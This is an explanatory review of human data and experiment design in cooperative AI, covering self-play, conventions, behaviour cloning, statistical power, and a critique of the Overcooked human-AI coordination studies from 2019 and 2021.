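# Human data and study design for cooperative AI: what to collect from people, and how

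## Why cooperation needs data about people, and what kinds there are

A cooperative AI system is a program that works with people on a task, such as playing on their team in a game, finding a way past pedestrians, or drafting an advertisement with a colleague. Its success depends on the people as much as on the program, because a move that helps one partner can get in another's way. Developers therefore collect human data, or records of how people act, choose and judge, to build and test these systems. The data come from experiments and from the logs of games and services that people were already using.

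Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building machines that learn and think with people*, say that a good machine partner should understand us, that we should understand it, and that both should know enough about the world to have common ground. They also reject two extreme views of people, that they are perfectly rational and that they are too unpredictable to model. A program could calculate what a perfectly rational partner would do without any data about people, and the data would be useless if people were too unpredictable to model.

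### Opponents and partners

A program can learn to beat people at a game without any data about people. The usual method is self-play, in which the program, or agent, plays the game repeatedly with copies of itself and shifts towards the choices that brought it more reward. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) lists chess, Go and poker among the two-player games in which variants of self-play have produced superhuman play. This is a little surprising because people do not play like copies of the agent, so a human opponent keeps taking it into positions it rarely encountered in training, where one might expect it to play badly.

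Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, attribute its success to the games being competitive, and explain the point with two small game trees. In both, the agent moves left or right, then the person moves left or right, and the game ends.

The first game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent plans for the reply that is worst for it. If it goes right, the person's best reply is left, and the agent gets 3. The agent expects to get less by going left, again assuming the person replies well, so it goes right. If the person then replies right by mistake, the agent gets 7 instead of 3.

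In the second game, both players receive the same reward, which makes it a common-payoff task. The best outcome is worth 8, and the players reach it if the agent goes left and the person then goes right. The agent goes left, assuming the person will also see this and go right. The person goes left by mistake, and both receive 1, the lowest reward in the tree.

Let p be the chance that the person makes the mistake. The agent's average reward is 3(1 − p) + 7p = 3 + 4p in the competitive game and 8(1 − p) + p = 8 − 7p in the shared one. An agent that wrongly assumes p = 0 still gets at least the 3 it expected in the competitive game, but in the shared game it gets 7p less than it expected on average. The size of p can also change which move is best. Suppose we added a safer move to the shared game that always gave 5. Going left would then be better on average only if 8 − 7p were more than 5,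 which means p below 3/7. Well-trained copies of the agent do not make this mistake, so self-play will not correct the assumption that p = 0, and p has to be estimated by observing people play.

The guarantee in the competitive case is also limited to two-player zero-sum games in which self-play has reached an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Most joint work is either common-payoff, where all players receive the same reward, or mixed-motive, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Teams of people and programs had done well in the video game Dota and in Capture the Flag when Carroll and colleagues wrote, but the program's individual skill could explain those results without any coordination with its human teammates.

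### Conventions

A partnership can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor can pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. If one keeps right and the other left, they end up face to face, though neither chose a bad side. Keeping right is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate, each of which succeeds only if the partners share it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in treating a convention as a regularity that sustains itself and resolves a choice among alternatives. A convention gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. A step to the right moves a person half a metre, and the person coming the other way also reads it as an offer of the other side.

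In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022), volunteers played a shop clerk and a customer who repeatedly crossed in narrow corridors. When both kept walking on the same side, one of them stopped and let the other pass. A robot in that corridor needs to know which side people there pass on and what they do when both choose the same side, and it can't work out either from the corridor's geometry. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes an earlier strategy in which the robot moves over early to the culturally appropriate side. Deciding who has priority when the parties are unequal raises the same difficulty. A pedestrian has more to lose in a collision than a driver does, and according to *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), an agent that treats an unequal meeting as a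 symmetric optimisation problem can misjudge what people find acceptable.

Self-play also produces conventions, but which ones is largely accidental. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) contains a three-player toy game that shows this. Chance deals A or B. The first player sends one of two signals, and everyone gets 1 if both other players then choose the action that matches the deal, and 0 otherwise. The rules don't give either signal a meaning. The first signal may come to mean "play a" in one training run and "play b" in another, and each group scores 1 every time on its own. But if the sender from one run plays with the receivers from the other, the team scores 0 every time, which is worse than if the receivers ignored the signal and always played a.

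The card game Hanabi is a less artificial example. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. Agents trained on the game learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Carroll and colleagues remark that no human would immediately understand this.

Training might instead remove the arbitrary conventions. Research on zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner never met in training, tries something like this. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) presents a method that looks for strategies that still work if the partner has broken ties differently. In its example game, two strangers each pull a lever and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers look alike and give a reward of 1, while a tenth looks different and gives 0.9. Strangers who try for the 1 will match only one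 time in nine, so both should pull the tenth lever.

That works if both sides reason this way, but people bring their own conventions. One community of Hanabi players publishes and teaches a system of them. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) argues that methods designed to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners that use them.

An agent therefore needs correct expectations about its human partners, but it may not have to get them by training on human records. Carroll and colleagues allowed that training on a wide enough variety of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and later work on Overcooked, the cooking game they used, pursued training without human data. Whatever the training method, researchers still need to find out whether people can work with the resulting agent.

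### Four kinds of data and three uses

Developers use human data to train an AI partner, to build a model of people, and to test a finished system. Whether a dataset suits one of these uses depends mostly on whom the people in it were interacting with.

| Kind of data | Training a partner | Building a model of people | Testing a finished system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-human play | Suitable, by imitation or through a model | The natural starting point | Indirect: a benchmark, or a model that stands in for people |
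| Human-AI play | Possible once a first agent exists | Corrects the model for behaviour towards machines | The most direct evidence |
| Ratings and choices between partners | Possible, as a reward for the agent | Covers preferences, not moves | Needed beside the score |
| Archives of ordinary activity | Suitable where the archive is large | Suitable for the kind of people in the archive | Unsuitable: nobody in it has met the new system |

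Human-human data exist before there is any agent, and they contain the conventions that people already share. The simplest way to turn them into a model is behaviour cloning. For each recorded moment the model receives a description of the situation and outputs a probability for every possible action; training adjusts it until the action that the person really took gets a high probability. (Formally, training minimises the average of −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded action a in situation s.)

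Developers can use such a clone as the partner, although it typically does no better than the people it copies. They can also train a second agent with the clone, so that the agent gets used to a roughly human partner. A clone can also replace people in a test, as a human proxy, and Fukushima and Puphal attribute the spread of this practice to the cost of testing with people. The proxy then has to be built from a separate set of records, or the agent will be tested with the same model it trained with.

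A clone is least reliable in situations that the records don't cover. After a small error, it can end up in a situation no recorded player ever faced, and it has to guess from there. Human-human data always leave one large gap of this kind, because games between two people don't show how either would treat a machine that never gives way. Carroll and colleagues suggest filling it by periodically recording people's games with the current version of the agent and retraining the model on them. Such human-AI data go out of date quickly, because people's behavior in those games is partly a response to one particular agent.

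Scores from human-AI play measure how much a team got done, but not whether the person would want to play again. To find that out, researchers ask people for ratings or let them choose which partner to continue with. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, caution that people's answers shift with their mood and the wording of the question, and that people like to present themselves well. Behaviour can mislead too, since someone who stands close to a robot may feel safe or may be curious about it. They recommend collecting both self-reports and behavioural data.

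Archives are large, and the people in them had their own reasons for taking part, but they are also self-selected. Fukushima and Puphal, for example, took their games from a platform used by a Hanabi community that teaches conventions, and they note that their estimates describe taught play, not typical human play. A user simulator, a language model prompted to act as a customer or other user, is a model of people. It can generate any amount of text, but only data from real users can show whether that text resembles theirs.

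### Comparing two partners

Suppose a laboratory has two AI partners for a cooking game. Partner A learned through self-play, and partner B learned by playing with a model trained to imitate people. The laboratory wants to know which is the better partner for people.

Each partner is a condition of the experiment, and volunteers should be matched to partners by a random number generator, a method called random assignment. If volunteers chose for themselves, the keen players might all pick A. If the morning's volunteers got A and the afternoon's got B, the time of day could explain the result. Hoffman and Zhao rule out even strict alternation between A and B. With random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance before they play, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

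In a between-participant design, each volunteer meets only A or only B. In a within-participant design, each meets both, and the laboratory compares two scores from the same person, so a gifted player raises both scores. Frank, Braginsky and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentology*, recommend within-participant designs wherever they are possible. The chapter *Design* relates the number of participants, N, in the two designs by N(within) = N(between) × (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between a person's results in the two conditions. At ρ = 0 a within-participant design needs half as many people, and at ρ = 0.75 it needs an eighth as many.

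If volunteers play with both partners, they have had practice by the second game. Counterbalancing has half the volunteers play with A first and half with B first, so practice helps both partners equally. The averages still mislead if volunteers learn to work around A's odd habits and keep doing so with B, while playing with B first has no such effect on their game with A. The laboratory should at least check whether the order changes the result. Meeting both partners also makes the purpose of the study easier to guess, and some volunteers will then try to produce the result they think the laboratory wants, which is called a demand effect.

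Incentives determine whether volunteers play the game the researchers intend. Volunteers paid a flat fee earn the most per hour by finishing quickly, even if the screen shows a shared team score. A bonus tied to that score makes the task actually common-payoff. Bonuses matter at least as much in mixed-motive tasks, because points with no monetary value may not create the conflict of interest under study.

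The laboratory also has to define "better". The soups a team delivers are easy to count, but the count could be high even if partner A did all the cooking while the volunteer stood aside. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A questionnaire about trust has a similar problem, because a person can report trusting a partner and still refuse to rely on it.

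Now suppose 40 volunteers play ten games each. That gives 400 scores, but not 400 independent observations, because a good player tends to do well in all ten games. The unit of analysis, meaning whatever counts as one independent observation, is the person here. In a game between two people, it would be the pair. Fukushima and Puphal's main archive holds 9,017 plays by 155 players, but only 95 pairs, so they resample whole pairs to calculate their margins of error.

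For n people with k games each, the variance of the average score is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk), where σ_b² is the variance between people and σ_w² is the variance between one person's games. Extra games per person shrink only the second term. If the two variances are equal, 400 scores from 40 people playing 10 games each are worth about 73 independent scores. More games per person help most when each person's own results vary a lot. *Power contours* (2021) also identifies this condition.

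The number of volunteers a study needs depends on the statistical power it aims for, which is the probability of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. Suppose B is really better than A by d = 0.5. Hoffman and Zhao calculate that a between-participant study with 15 people per partner has a power of .26, so the laboratory would miss the difference about three times in four. To reach the conventional target of .80, the study needs 64 people per partner, or 128 in total. By the formula above, a within-participant study with ρ = 0.5 would need about 32 people in total.

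Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, prefers to plan for a smaller effect, d = 0.4, which requires 52 people for a simple within-participant comparison. Besides missing real effects, small studies tend to exaggerate the ones they find, because only differences inflated by chance are large enough to pass the significance test. For the same reason, Brysbaert considers a small pilot study unreliable for estimating d, although a pilot is still a good way to find out whether the instructions confuse people.

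The laboratory can preregister its study by committing in a public registry, before the first volunteer arrives, to its hypotheses, sample size, rules for excluding people, and statistical tests. Without preregistration, it might try five measures and report only the one on which B won, or keep recruiting until the difference became significant. Hoffman and Zhao compare inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results to shooting first and then drawing the target around the hole.

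Even a study this careful covers only one set of volunteers, one game and two agents. External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks and systems, and students or regular online workers are a poor sample of humanity. Fischer, in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a reply to Hoffman and Zhao, thinks their approach is too narrow. She argues that context, culture and the course of an interaction all affect how people interpret a signal, and that the preoccupation with replicability makes field studies nearly impossible. The corridor example partly supports her. A laboratory could run a flawless experiment on which side a robot should take and get an answer that is wrong in another country. But it would still need random assignment in that country to show that the choice of side made the difference, rather than something else about the robot or the corridor.

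## Overcooked, 2019: training a partner on a small set of human games

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version to test whether an agent works better with people after training with a model of people. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Both players get 20 points for each delivery. At each time step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example by picking up an onion.

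Overcooked has since become the standard test for this kind of work. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use it to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. They still build their human proxies from the 2019 human games, so the details of that small dataset matter beyond the original study.

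| Kitchen | What makes it hard | Lowest score kept | Human games kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a tiny space and keep colliding | 220 | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 280 | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | Both walk round a ring and have to agree on a direction | 150 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | 160 | 12 |
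| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round, but this isn't obvious | 180 | 15 |

### From 76 games to two clones per kitchen

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A game lasted about 1,200 time steps, so each kitchen has about 18,000 steps of play. Two people act at every step, giving about 36,000 examples of a person choosing an action. These examples contain less information than 36,000 independent ones would, because consecutive steps are nearly identical and at most 34 people produced the examples for any one kitchen.

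Carroll and colleagues randomly split each kitchen's games into two halves. They trained one clone on the first half for the agent to practise with, and a second clone, the human proxy, on the other half for testing the agent. In Forced Coordination, that left six games for each clone.

With so little data, it matters a lot how each situation is described to the model. The complete description of a kitchen is a stack of grids, one for each kind of object or fact. A network given these grids has to learn from examples that an onion two squares to the left means much the same thing wherever the cook is standing. So that the clones didn't have to learn this, the researchers described each situation to them with 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest ready pot. The agents that learned by trial and error got the complete grids,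 since they could play as many practice games as they needed.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, later tried cloning without the hand-made features. They trained a single clone on 20 games, each from a different kitchen, and it never delivered a soup when it played with a copy of itself. Their "human" games came from a simulated person, and covering many kitchens with one model is harder than the 2019 task. The clone failed partly because it waited too much. The game runs so fast that people stand still in about 55% of time steps, so a clone can predict them quite well by giving too much probability to "wait".

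To address this, Yang and colleagues started the clone from the weights of a self-play agent, which could already cook, and then trained it on the human games. The clone's prediction error hardly changed, but its score came much closer to the simulated person's. Two clones can therefore predict people about equally well but play very differently. An agent that practised with the plain clone also did worse than one trained by self-play, which uses no model of people. They ran all these tests with simulated people.

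Even with good features, the 2019 clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other forever, so Carroll and colleagues made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. Randomness also turned out to be important when they tested a planner, a program that searches ahead for the best sequence of moves given what the clone will do. To keep the search manageable, they made the clones always choose their most probable action. When the planner had planned for one clone but played with the other, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

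Cloning also blends people together, because training on everyone's records pushes π(a | s) towards the share of recorded players who took action a in situation s. Suppose half the players in Coordination Ring always went clockwise and half always went anticlockwise. Where the two routes split, the best clone would go each way with probability 1/2. It might go clockwise on one trip and anticlockwise on the next, which none of the players did. A network without memory can't keep to one player's habit, because it has no record of which habit it has been following.

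Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, checked how much of the range of human play the 2019 clones reproduce. For each game in three of the kitchens, they computed the share of the onions that a given player put in the pots and the share of the soups that player delivered. Some people mostly cook and others mostly deliver, but the clones' games fell in a narrow part of the range that the human games covered. An agent can therefore do well with these clones without having met some common ways of dividing the work.

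### Which people the clones stand for

Before training, Carroll and colleagues threw out games that ended early or had very low scores. They set the cut-offs at roughly what one person could earn alone. (The 160 in Forced Coordination must rest on some other judgement, because one person can't deliver anything alone there.) This is a reasonable way to remove workers who wandered off, but it can also remove pairs who scored badly because both were beginners or because they kept blocking each other. An agent meant for the general public will meet plenty of such partners, but the clones represent pairs who had already managed to cooperate.

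The researchers trained five clones on each half of the data, with different random starting points, then chose one training clone and one proxy by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher. They reasoned that a clone usually plays worse than the people it copies, so a slightly better proxy is a more realistic stand-in for a person. When paired with themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average human in the first three kitchens but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

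Score is a crude guide to realism, though. A clone can reach a human score without playing like a human, and Yang and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised the recorded games would match their scores exactly. Choosing one proxy also means that each kitchen has only one simulated partner. The error bars in the simulations come from training each kind of agent five times and averaging over 100 games, so they reflect randomness in training but not differences between people.

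### Training with the clone

Carroll and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, as in self-play, but with the clone as its partner. They treated the clone as part of the game environment. When they used the clone from the start, the agent tended to learn to leave the cooking to a competent clone, since the team score went up whichever of them cooked. They therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone, except in Forced Coordination, where the team can't make soup if either player is idle.

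The researchers compared the clone-trained agent with one trained purely by self-play and one from population-based training, in which several agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. Each agent played 400-step games with the proxy. The two agents that had never trained with a human model did extremely well with partners trained the same way but badly with the proxy, and struggled even to match the clone's own results with it. The clone-trained agent beat both and came closer to the ceiling, which the researchers estimated by training another agent with the test proxy itself.

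The failures were often easy to understand. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. If its partner started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top pot, which nobody was filling.

These results don't quite prove that human data made the difference. A clone is a much more erratic partner than a copy of the agent, so training with it exposes the agent to more situations, and perhaps any erratic partner would have worked as well. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because population-based training also provides varied partners and still failed. But their population contained only three agents, so it didn't provide much variety. A better control would have been an agent trained with an equally erratic partner built without human data.

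### The test with sixty people

The researchers then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each to play with one of the three agents, a between-participant design. Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. It did worst relative to the others in the kitchens where the clones were poor. In some kitchens, a person and this agent outscored two people playing together.

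An analysis of variance gave F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01, for the effect of the agent. F compares the differences between the agents' averages with the variation within each group, so a large F is hard to attribute to chance. The 2 is the number of agents minus one. The 224 is the residual degrees of freedom, or roughly the number of independent observations left after estimating the averages. Sixty people in three groups would leave only 57, so the analysis must have counted games rather than people.

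The unit of analysis should have been the person. How much this matters depends on r, the correlation between one person's games after removing differences between kitchens. With k games per person, clustering inflates F by a factor of roughly 1 + (k − 1)r, and about four usable games per person remained. With 57 degrees of freedom, an r of 0.2 would reduce F to about 4.1 (p ≈ .02), and an r of 0.4 would reduce it to about 3.0 (p ≈ .06). The published result might therefore not hold if the correlation is strong.

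A mixed-effects model would estimate the correlation from the data instead of assuming that it is zero. For person i in kitchen j, it could take the form

score = overall average + effect of the agent + effect of the kitchen + u_i + ε_ij,

where u_i is how much better or worse person i plays in general, and ε_ij is whatever is peculiar to that game. Since each person met only one agent, the model judges the difference between agents against the variation between people. It can also use everyone's remaining games when some are missing. Adding a term for each combination of agent and kitchen would show whether the advantage really depends on the kitchen, as the averages suggest.

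Missing games are a bigger problem here than the choice of model. According to the appendix, the researchers reviewed the recordings and removed 41 of what should have been 300 games. In some, the participant did nothing or the game was cut short. In many others, participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way. These participants knew they were playing with an AI, and the researchers guessed that they wanted to find out where it would fail.

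The removals were spread fairly evenly, with 15 games for population-based training, 11 for self-play and 15 for the clone-trained agent. Still, whether a person cooperates can depend on how the agent behaves. A frustrating partner may make someone give up on the soup and start blocking doorways, and removing that game removes evidence of the agent's weakness. A rule fixed in advance and applied by someone who didn't know which agent was playing would have addressed most of this concern.

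Carroll and colleagues do report the analysis with these games put back, which is to their credit. The effect drops to F(2,250) = 4.10. The clone-trained agent still beats population-based training, but its advantage over self-play is no longer significant, at p = .06. The appendix gives p < .01 for the overall effect, which seems to be a slip. With three groups, p = (1 + 2F/ν)^(−ν/2), where ν is the residual degrees of freedom, and this comes to about .018. Correcting for clustering with r = 0.2 would raise it to about .09. (The degrees of freedom also grew by only 26 when the games came back, so presumably some of the 41 were broken games that stayed out of both analyses.)

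Yu and colleagues later made use of people's urge to experiment by letting participants play freely with each agent and rank how helpful it was before telling them to score as high as possible. They also inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's actions, because people in earlier tests disliked partners so fast that they themselves could contribute little. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that people take three or four actions in the time the game allows for ten. The 2019 agents played at full speed, so some of the team's score may reflect the agent's speed rather than coordination.

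### People adapt, and a fixed clone does not

The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think the main reason is that people learn how their partner behaves. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter after picking up a soup, even if someone was standing in the way. People noticed this and learned to move. The proxy couldn't learn this, because its action probabilities in a given situation stay the same however often it has collided with the same partner. Human adaptation helps inflexible agents most, since people have less to adjust to when a partner already works well with them.

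This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate it. The proxy and the training clone had the same features, the same type of network and the same rule for getting unstuck, and both learned from the same pool of workers, so the clone-trained agent had in effect practised with a model much like the proxy. After the human study, the researchers also improved the agents' training settings but reran only the simulations, so the simulated and human results come from different agents.

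The 76 human-human games couldn't have taught the clones this kind of adaptation, because nobody in them played with a machine. In the test's human-AI games, the clones still predicted people's actions much better than the self-play agents did. So the clones had learned something about how people play, but they couldn't adapt during a game.

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tried to model one form of adaptation directly. Suppose a person and a robot have to fetch a fire extinguisher and a hose, one each, and can't talk. The person is nearer the hose. A robot that predicts the person will take the nearest tool will go to the distant extinguisher. If the person is watching, the robot can instead head for the hose, and the person will see this and go for the extinguisher.

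In their model, the person has some initial belief about which goal g the AI is pursuing and updates it after every move by Bayes' rule:

P(g | moves so far) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Here π is a behaviour clone, so the person assumes that the AI moves towards a goal as a person would. The researchers trained one agent with a simulated partner that reasons this way and another with an ordinary clone. They divided 400 Mechanical Turk workers among five agents, and each worker played 30 rounds of a game in which both players had to reach matching goals. The agent trained with the reasoning partner did significantly better than all the others. The one trained with the ordinary clone beat self-play but did not differ reliably from Fictitious Co-Play, a method that uses no human data.

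The clone was 79% accurate on held-out players from the experiment that produced its data, but 73% accurate in this one. Adaptation could explain some of the drop, but the task had also changed, since the second group had to choose a goal and the first had been told which one to reach. It is a little surprising that the belief model helped so much, because people asked to name an agent's goal from its ordinary moves were right only 55 to 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. Perhaps the agent learned to move in ways that made its goal clear. The model also treats the way people draw inferences as fixed, though it may change in someone who works with an agent for weeks.

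### After the single clone

The 2019 method, which trained one agent against one clone in each kitchen, is now mainly a baseline. Its most direct successor still uses human records but drops the assumption that a single clone can represent every player. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model that predicts a player's next action from the situation, the player's own past moves and a short list of numbers, z, that encodes a style. Each practice game uses a new z, so the agent gets a new partner who keeps the same style throughout the game. This removes the blending problem, because a clockwise player and an anticlockwise player can have different values of z.

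The model can learn from human games, from games between simulated agents, or from both. In tests with real people, Liang and colleagues found that training on human data worked very well, particularly in a new and more complicated kitchen, which contradicted earlier published comparisons. This suggests that much of the weakness of the 2019 approach came from relying on a single clone. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) also searches such a model for partners the agent handles badly and trains the agent with them.

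Other researchers train without human games. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with a varied set of simulated partners in a huge number of automatically generated kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had proposed a similar experiment to test whether human data were needed at all. In tests with 73 people in two of the original kitchens, neither of which it had trained in, the agent scored higher than five competing agents.

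Researchers still use clones to test agents. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports scores with a cloned partner next to scores with human participants, and so do Zhang and colleagues. This is a sensible use, since testing with a clone costs almost nothing and can expose a hopeless agent before anyone pays participants. The human proxies for Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy were trained on far more data than the Overcooked clones, drawn from large archives of online games.

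The human tests have also become more careful. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) hides from participants which agent they are playing with, counterbalances the order and asks for a rating after every game. The statistical analysis has not always been as careful. Each of the 73 people in the study by Zhang and colleagues played with all six agents, but the researchers compared the scores with Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people. Here the mistake probably made real differences harder to detect, because it gives up the main advantage of a within-participant design, which is that each person's scores can be compared with each other.

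## Overcooked since 2021: training without human data, testing with people

The 2019 experiment left open whether the clone-trained agent did well because its practice partner resembled a person, or only because that partner was erratic. Strouse, McKee and colleagues pursued the second possibility in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained an agent with a large pool of artificial partners, none copied from a person, and it scored higher with real people than an agent trained with a human clone. Their test with people was also much better designed than the 2019 test.

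### A pool of 96 artificial partners

Strouse and colleagues call their method Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differed only in their random starting weights, but this is enough for them to settle on different conventions, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise round Coordination Ring. The researchers saved three versions of each agent: before any training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners without extra training.

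They then trained a new agent, π, with partners drawn at random from this pool. Its goal was the highest average score across the pool,

(1/96) × [J(π, partner 1) + J(π, partner 2) + … + J(π, partner 96)],

where J is the expected team score for a pair. The partners no longer learned anything, so any adapting had to come from the new agent. Its network had a memory, which allowed it to base its choices on what the partner had done earlier in the game.

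The researchers also trained versions of the agent with different pools. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game.

| Training partners | With the human proxy | With a mixed set of unfamiliar agents | With untrained agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 agents at three stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 finished agents | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 finished agents with varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
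| 32 agents at three stages with varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The results in the last column are partly to be expected, since only the agents in the first and last rows had practised with untrained partners. The drop from 10.6 to 4.7 with the human proxy is more interesting because the proxy was nothing like an untrained network. With a pool of only four agents at three stages each, the new agent still delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, so 12 partners of mixed skill were better practice than 32 experts. Pools larger than 32 agents added little.

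A likely reason is that expert self-play agents never do some things that people do all the time. In the later human test, for example, people spent much less of the game moving than the partners that the researchers' self-play agents had trained with. An agent trained only with expert partners has little experience of a partner who stands still and blocks its way.

### The test with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service that finds participants for research. After a tutorial and a practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens, with the kitchens in random order. In each kitchen, they played with four different partners chosen at random from five agents: the Fictitious Co-Play agent, the version without the earlier stages, a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32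 that had trained together, and an agent trained with a human clone. All five agents used the same learning algorithm and network, so they differed only in whom they had practised with.

After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly, on a five-point scale. They earned $4.00 for taking part and $0.10 for each dish served. The bonus averaged $6.74, or about 67 dishes, so nearly two thirds of the pay depended on the team's performance.

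People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other. The t statistic (the difference between two averages divided by its standard error) was 7.8 against the clone-trained agent, 8.2 against the population-trained agent and 12.3 against the self-play agent, all with p < .001. It was 14.4 against the version without the earlier stages, so the result from the simulations held with people. In individual kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agent did about as well as the others or better.

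Unlike the 2019 analysis, this one included a term for each participant, but it assumed that the difference between two agents is the same for everyone. If some people work much better with one of the agents than others do, the t values are too high, though they could fall somewhat and still be significant.

The preferences are less clear-cut. Participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to self-play (p < .001), to the population-trained agent (p = .011) and to the clone-trained agent (p = .047). Strouse and colleagues describe this as a strong preference over all the baselines, which seems too strong for the last comparison. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, people sometimes favoured another agent.

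Participants also preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one (p = .003), although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries. Training with a model of people may have given the agent some quality that participants liked but the score did not measure. Without the preference question, the researchers would have concluded that the two agents were about equally good.

Recordings of the games suggest why the scores differed. In four of the five kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spent the most time moving, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around people, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

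### How many people a comparison needs

The 2019 test had about 20 people per agent. To see how much this limits a study, let σ be the standard deviation of people's scores with one partner. In a between-participant design with n people per partner, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of reaching p < .05, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are what significance requires, and the other 0.84 are a margin for unlucky samples. A difference of half a standard deviation therefore needs

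n ≈ 2 × (2.8/0.5)² ≈ 63

people per partner, or the familiar 64 after a small correction because σ also has to be estimated.

In a within-participant design, the researchers take the difference between each person's two scores, and the standard error becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)/N), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores and N is the total number of people. With ρ = 0.5, N is about 31, or 34 with the correction. The simple formula that relates the two designs gives 32.

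In a between-participant design with 20 people per partner, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(2/20), or about 0.9 standard deviations after the correction. Few improvements to an agent are likely to make a difference that large, which would mean that the average person playing with the better partner outscores about 82% of the people playing with the other.

The correlation ρ depends on how long people play. Suppose each person plays k games with each partner, and a better partner raises everyone's score by the same amount. Then

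ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²/k),

where σ_b² is again the variance between people and σ_w² the variance between one person's games. If the two variances are equal, ρ is 0.5 with one game per partner and 0.8 with four. A single short game is a noisy measure of how well someone plays, and a study that relies on one gives up part of the benefit of its design.

### The price of meeting every partner

People get better over 20 games, and some get tired. Randomising the order of the agents keeps these effects from consistently favouring one agent, but they still add noise.

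Random order helps less with carry-over, when habits learned with one partner affect the game with the next. Strouse and colleagues drew four different agents for each kitchen, so no agent followed itself within a kitchen. An agent that left people with bad habits would therefore lower the other agents' scores but hardly ever its own. The researchers could look for this by adding a term for the previous partner to the statistical model. They could also compare only each participant's first game, which only the practice game could have affected. But that comparison would be between participants, with about 23 people per agent, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more.

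The format of such a study may also affect what it measures. Someone who has met a dozen odd partners in 20 minutes has learned to watch what a new one does, and may be easier to work with than a beginner. A minute is also very little time to get used to a partner. One participant in the 2021 study wrote that finding a strategy took quite some time with some partners and was almost instant with others. Short games favour partners that people can adapt to quickly. In 2019 people learned to work around the habits of rigid agents, so the gap might narrow over weeks with a single partner.

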